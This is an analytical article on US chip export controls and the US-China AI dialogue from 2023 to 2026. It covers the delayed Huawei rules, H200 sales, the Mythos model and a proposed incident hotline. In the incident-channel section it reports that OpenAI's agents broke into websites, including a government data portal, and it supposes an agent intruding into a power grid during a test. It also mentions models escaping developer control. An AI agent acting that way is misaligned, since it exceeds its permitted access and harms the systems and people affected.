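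### Did diplomacy slow the controls?

Washington could also have delayed or softened controls to protect its diplomacy. There is good evidence that it did so at least once, before the two governments had agreed to any AI talks.

After the Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the State Department postponed several measures against China, according to Reuters' *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon*, which relied on internal emails and four sources. BIS had prepared rules to revoke export licenses for sales to Huawei, and one source said the legal text was already written. In late February, the Departments of Defense and Energy were ready to support the change, but Wendy Sherman, the deputy secretary of state, was not, because her department was trying to revive a visit by Blinken to Beijing. The four agencies never voted. A State Department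 official denied that Sherman had called the Commerce Department to delay any action on Huawei, but she could have opposed the rules without calling. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, attacked the State Department over the Reuters report in a public letter that May (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Slams State's 'Weakness and Passivity' on China Policy* (2023)).

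The Commerce Department finally revoked some of Huawei's licenses in May 2024, a week before the Geneva meeting. The timing suggests that the administration took less care to protect the AI talks than it had taken with Blinken's trip.

Diplomacy also affected the date of the October 2023 package, though not by much. In *US warned China to expect updated export curbs in October*, published two weeks before the package, Freifeld and Alper (2023) reported that officials wanted to avoid issuing it just before the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, in case Xi stayed away. If the rules were not ready by early October, they would probably have to wait until after the summit. The technical work was unfinished when the article appeared, and BIS issued the rules on October 17, later than planned but before the summit, accepting the risk that Xi would not attend.

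The administration doesn't seem to have softened that package for Beijing's sake. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the Commerce Department wanted to let Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. Three other departments and the White House refused, so the White House rejected a concession it could have offered Beijing before Woodside.

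Bad relations could also speed up the controls. Biden had approved the first package by early 2022. That August, China held military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi's visit, and a former official told The Wire China that they created an "enabling environment" and made the work more urgent. The official denied that the controls were a response to the exercises.

The December 2024 package is the most suspicious case. Eleven days after Lima, Hawkins (2024) reported in *US preps China chip curbs that stop short of early proposals* that the coming rules would be milder than some that officials had considered. The package was months late, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment. BIS also left out several factories it had considered for the Entity List, including plants belonging to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and the memory producer CXMT.

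But the reported reasons have nothing to do with Beijing. The officials and analysts quoted in Stars and Stripes blamed the need to satisfy the Dutch and Japanese governments and American toolmakers. Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls 'Under Pressure From Japan'* attributes CXMT's exemption to pressure from Japan, where the toolmaker Tokyo Electron has CXMT as a major customer. The State Department had held back the Huawei rules in 2023, but this time it joined the White House and two other departments in rejecting a looser version that the Commerce Department favored.

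Officials who had weakened a rule to protect the Lima meeting might not have admitted it. But several of those who spoke to reporters thought the package was too weak, and they would have had good reason to mention a concession to Xi. When the Trump administration later shelved technology restrictions during its trade truce with China, The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* openly linked the decision to the truce.

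### The limits of one case

The evidence comes from only one round of talks that took place and one that didn't. Several of the explanations would lead to delay, and they could all have been true at once. A Chinese official who resented the chip controls, doubted that AI was dangerous and expected a new American president in January had three reasons to put off setting a date, and probably couldn't have said which mattered most.

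Most of the people who have described the talks are American, and several helped design the controls or defended them, so they would find it awkward to conclude that the controls had ruined the talks. Chinese officials had an incentive to blame the controls, because that supported their case for removing them, yet they announced a second round of talks while the United States was still tightening the controls.

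The published accounts don't show whether either government proposed a date for further talks after August 2024. Knowing this would help more than further recollections of Geneva. If Washington proposed a date and Beijing didn't take it up, the chip controls become a more likely explanation, especially if Beijing gave them as its reason. If Washington never proposed one, its own priorities are at least part of the explanation.

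## What happened to AI talks when US chip policy changed after January 2025?

Donald Trump's administration loosened some of the chip controls in 2025 and held no official AI talks with China that year. The two governments took up AI again in spring 2026, after a new American model alarmed officials in both countries. The US was already tightening the controls again by that November, when the two governments promised closer cooperation on AI.

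### Chips for sale, but no talks

When Trump took office, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a license. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed one, which halted sales, and the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration promised to grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China a much better chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent. BIS replaced the presumption of denial for chips of that class with a case-by-case review in January 2026.

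Allowing H200 sales to China was a large concession on paper. The chip calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its total processing performance is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the 4,800 threshold in the Biden administration's rules. But few H200s had reached China by July 2026. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales there and did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. Chinese authorities had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

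Beijing was reluctant to buy American chips even though it had demanded for years that Washington lift the controls. It was probably trying to protect Chinese chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. It could want the right to buy chips and still prefer that China make its own. Because of this reluctance, Chinese companies received so few American chips that 2025 is a poor test of how Beijing behaves when it can get them.

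Trump also changed the purpose of the controls. Biden's officials had insisted that they were a matter of national security and not negotiable. Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China in return for a 25 percent payment to the US government. The payment does not make the chip any less useful to China's military, so accepting it showed that he would relax the controls for money. He did not ask for anything on AI safety. Anyone who still hoped to trade chips for safety commitments now had less to offer, because the US had already agreed to the H200 sales.

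Washington showed little interest in AI talks in 2025. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that during the transition he had urged Trump's team to "pick up that dialogue", but that its view of AI was "far more laissez-faire". He may have overstated the contrast, since he was describing a rival administration and wanted the talks to continue, but Trump's public position supports him. Even in November 2026, after agreeing to a dialogue, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Beijing seems to have been more open to the subject. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese readout listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, although it did not mention risk.

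### Alarm over Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company restricted access to it. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" and had not yet decided how formal the channel should be.

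Mythos probably changed minds because its dangers were concrete and immediate. In Geneva, the Americans had talked about systems that might one day escape human control, which the Chinese delegates found theoretical. Singer pointed out that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning that AI could enable large-scale attacks on American banks. Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Beijing therefore had to worry both about American models that could attack Chinese networks and about criminals misusing Chinese companies' models.

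Washington's shift toward talks seems to have come from a small group around the president. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance, and that most of them saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The first session took place about four months later, roughly two months less than the gap between the Woodside summit and the Geneva meeting.

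### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, led the Chinese side, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Stanciuc (2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

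The session was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it the first AI dialogue held under those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment. Washington had taken chips off the AI agenda but moved AI into the forum where the two governments negotiate trade.

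This arrangement has an advantage over the Geneva meeting, because Chinese officials can protest against the chip controls in another session of the same consultations, without using up the time for AI. Bessent and He also have far more authority than the mid-level officials who met in Geneva. But the people discussing AI safety are also negotiating over tariffs and minerals, so they can easily make progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. If the trade truce collapses, the AI dialogue may end too.

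Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two countries agreed to establish an AI dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", hold the next round in November, and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House described a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the American account also claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua kept the usual term.

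Apart from the name, the two accounts were much closer than those of the Woodside meeting, when the Chinese descriptions of the agreement mentioned neither risk nor safety. In 2026 Xinhua included risks in its description of the dialogue's purpose. The Chinese government had therefore told its own public that the talks were partly about danger, though it could still bring up chips under "benefits". A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said Beijing was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

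Some observers wanted much more from the summit. Jeffrey Prescott complained in a Carnegie Endowment commentary that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen "ceremony over action".

### What an incident channel would have to settle

By then, OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such an agent got into a Chinese power company's control system during a test, Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from an American company's servers and might reasonably suspect an American attack. A quick message from Washington could explain the accident and help them stop the agent.

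Beijing would still have to believe the message, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have reason to call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche made a similar point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the same article whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer the line in each country. A stolen model, an intrusion and a market crash would each involve different officials.

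Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed an agenda for the November talks in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. People involved on the Chinese side had told the account that time was very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behavior amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The commentary also called for more countries to have a voice.

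This is very different from the Chinese delegation's reported attitude in Geneva. A commentator close to the Chinese state thought the two governments should have a procedure for when a model escapes from its developers. The commentary is not an official position, but it shows that by autumn 2026 Chinese state media could discuss loss of control as a practical problem. The two governments would still find it hard to agree on penalties for failing to report an accident, because neither would want to admit to the other that it had hidden one.

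### New controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit

On November 15, 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in data centers abroad, a practice that BIS had asked for comments on in 2023 but had done little to limit. The new rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across all the chips:

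12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per chip ≈ 760 H200s

A Chinese company could therefore still rent several hundred leading chips in one place, but not the thousands that developers often use to train a leading model. The limit also applies to linked data centers that share a workload. The rule can cover chips already installed abroad if the data center later rents them to a restricted customer. BIS also began requiring licenses for certain advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

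The same rule formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule, eighteen months after the administration had said it would not enforce it. The title of The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) suggests that much of the older approach survived. Biden's rule tried to stop diversion by limiting how many chips most countries could buy, whereas Trump's calls for data centers anywhere to identify their customers. The Legal 500 calls the new rule the Trump administration's most significant effort so far to regulate AI-related exports.

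Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored selling chips to China, while Bessent was more cautious, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). BIS is part of Lutnick's department, but in its announcement it credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent was thus responsible for both the AI dialogue and the department that had helped draft the newest controls, a position similar to Chhabra's in Geneva.

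The rule was due to take effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting was still warm. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, breaking with almost five decades of practice, and the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI and drug control. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. He also said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he expected China to make its own if it couldn't buy American ones.

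### The exchange due in November

Preparations for the next round of talks were well advanced before the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times reported that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways to keep humans in control of decisions. Those talks would be more technical than the ones the Biden administration had planned for Geneva, when it ruled out technical collaboration. Exchanging practices falls short of joint research, but it would give both governments a reason to send people who know how to test a model.

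UDN reported that the meeting was set for November 27 and that officials had worked online and in person on the agenda and participant list. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th, and neither the final agenda nor any result is known.

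If the meeting took place, the two governments held a second session within about ten weeks of the first, which the Biden administration never did. If they postponed it, the remote-access rule would be an obvious possible cause, but so would a crowded calendar in a month when the presidents had just met.

### Did Beijing still tie safety to containment?

Chinese officials kept objecting to the controls in 2026, but mostly outside the AI dialogue. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute over the new restrictions. On the day of the meeting, its spokesperson said China "firmly opposes" them and hoped to work through the trade council and related channels, but he did not threaten the AI talks (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*).

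Beijing had practical reasons for restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials blamed the latest controls on divisions within the American administration and so had an incentive to stay close to Trump. The same incentive would lead them to continue any dialogue he cared about, whether or not they took the subject seriously. Beijing's restraint over AI is therefore weak evidence that it no longer saw safety proposals as a form of containment.

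Former American officials doubted it. Sullivan said in May 2026 that Chinese officials suspect a trap. Center told WVIA in September that Beijing might treat American worries about safety as an opportunity for Chinese companies to push their models around the world, without discussing how safe they were, while American companies debated slowing down. But he also thought that China's leaders were speaking about risk more openly than before, and that having several capable models had given China confidence. If China feels less far behind, it has less reason to fear that a safety agreement would keep it behind.

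### What the comparison can and cannot show

| Date | US chip policy | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Administration requires a license for the H20 | None |
| July–August 2025 | Administration agrees to license H20 sales | None |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Trump permits H200 sales; BIS moves to case-by-case review | None |
| May 2026 | H200 policy still in place | Trump and Xi agree to talks in Beijing |
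| September 2026 | H200 policy still in place | First session; agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips | Shenzhen summit promises cooperation; next round due |

AI talks did not revive when Trump relaxed the chip controls in July and December 2025, which suggests that the controls were not the main obstacle. The talks revived in May 2026, when the H200 policy had been in place for months and few of the chips had arrived. New controls in November 2026 did not immediately end the talks, and the presidents still promised more cooperation.

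The timing suggests that Mythos, rather than looser chip controls, led to the talks, and the Los Angeles Times's sources give it as the reason for the discussions before the Beijing summit. But Trump was visiting China anyway, and two presidents looking for something to announce might have included AI even without Mythos. Looser controls may also have helped, even if the timing doesn't show it, because Beijing might have been less willing to respond to the alarm over Mythos if Washington had spent 2025 tightening the rules.

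The comparison with the Biden years is even weaker because so much else changed. Trump treats the controls as negotiable and values his friendship with Xi. China's models have improved, and AI agents have caused real incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions on AI. If he is right, the lead that the controls were supposed to protect may have made Washington more willing to talk, but the only evidence for this is Chan's interpretation of Trump.

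### What to do about chips and safety now

Nearly everyone who wants AI talks in 2026 wants them to be narrow, but they disagree about what threatens the talks. Catherine Thorbecke, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, wants to keep AI safety separate from trade, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. But the two governments have placed the dialogue under their trade consultations. Moving it elsewhere would protect it from a tariff dispute, but it might lose the attention of Bessent and He.

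Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, would start with how to test models for extreme risks. The two governments could compare how they organize red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the problem. He would not let them share the prompts that make a model reveal sensitive data, or the specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into models. He also wants American companies to advise the government, because they know best which details would give away a secret. His plan depends on officials being able to distinguish testing methods from dangerous instructions, and companies have a commercial interest in where that line is drawn.

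In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) start from a similar view, that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have "plenty to talk about". Abiri wants them to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be harder than exchanging test methods, because each government would have to impose the requirements on its own companies.

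Center is more worried about being cheated. He advises Washington to keep its expectations low, to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to, and to keep leading in every part of AI. He accepts that the two countries might still cooperate on a few specific national security risks. Each side could check the other's published safety tests by running them itself, but it could not easily find out about an accident that a laboratory had kept quiet. The Los Angeles Times describes a related fear that Beijing will win easier terms by pleading that it is behind, as many in Washington believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

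Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the chip controls have failed. If he is right, Washington is harming its diplomacy with China for very little benefit. Some evidence supports his view. Center puts the leading Chinese companies only a few months behind the American ones, despite four years of controls. Chinese developers may also be catching up by a method that chip rules barely affect. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. It did not accuse the Chinese government.

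The main reply to Mallaby is that the leaders of Chinese laboratories complain that they lack compute. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". The laboratory leaders may exaggerate the shortage to win more government support, and a lack of money is also part of their problem, but their complaints are hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls have had no effect. The controls could also be working even if the gap is only a few months, because without them there might be no gap. Mallaby's case is stronger if the aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as Sullivan put it in 2022, than if it was only to make China's progress slower and more expensive.
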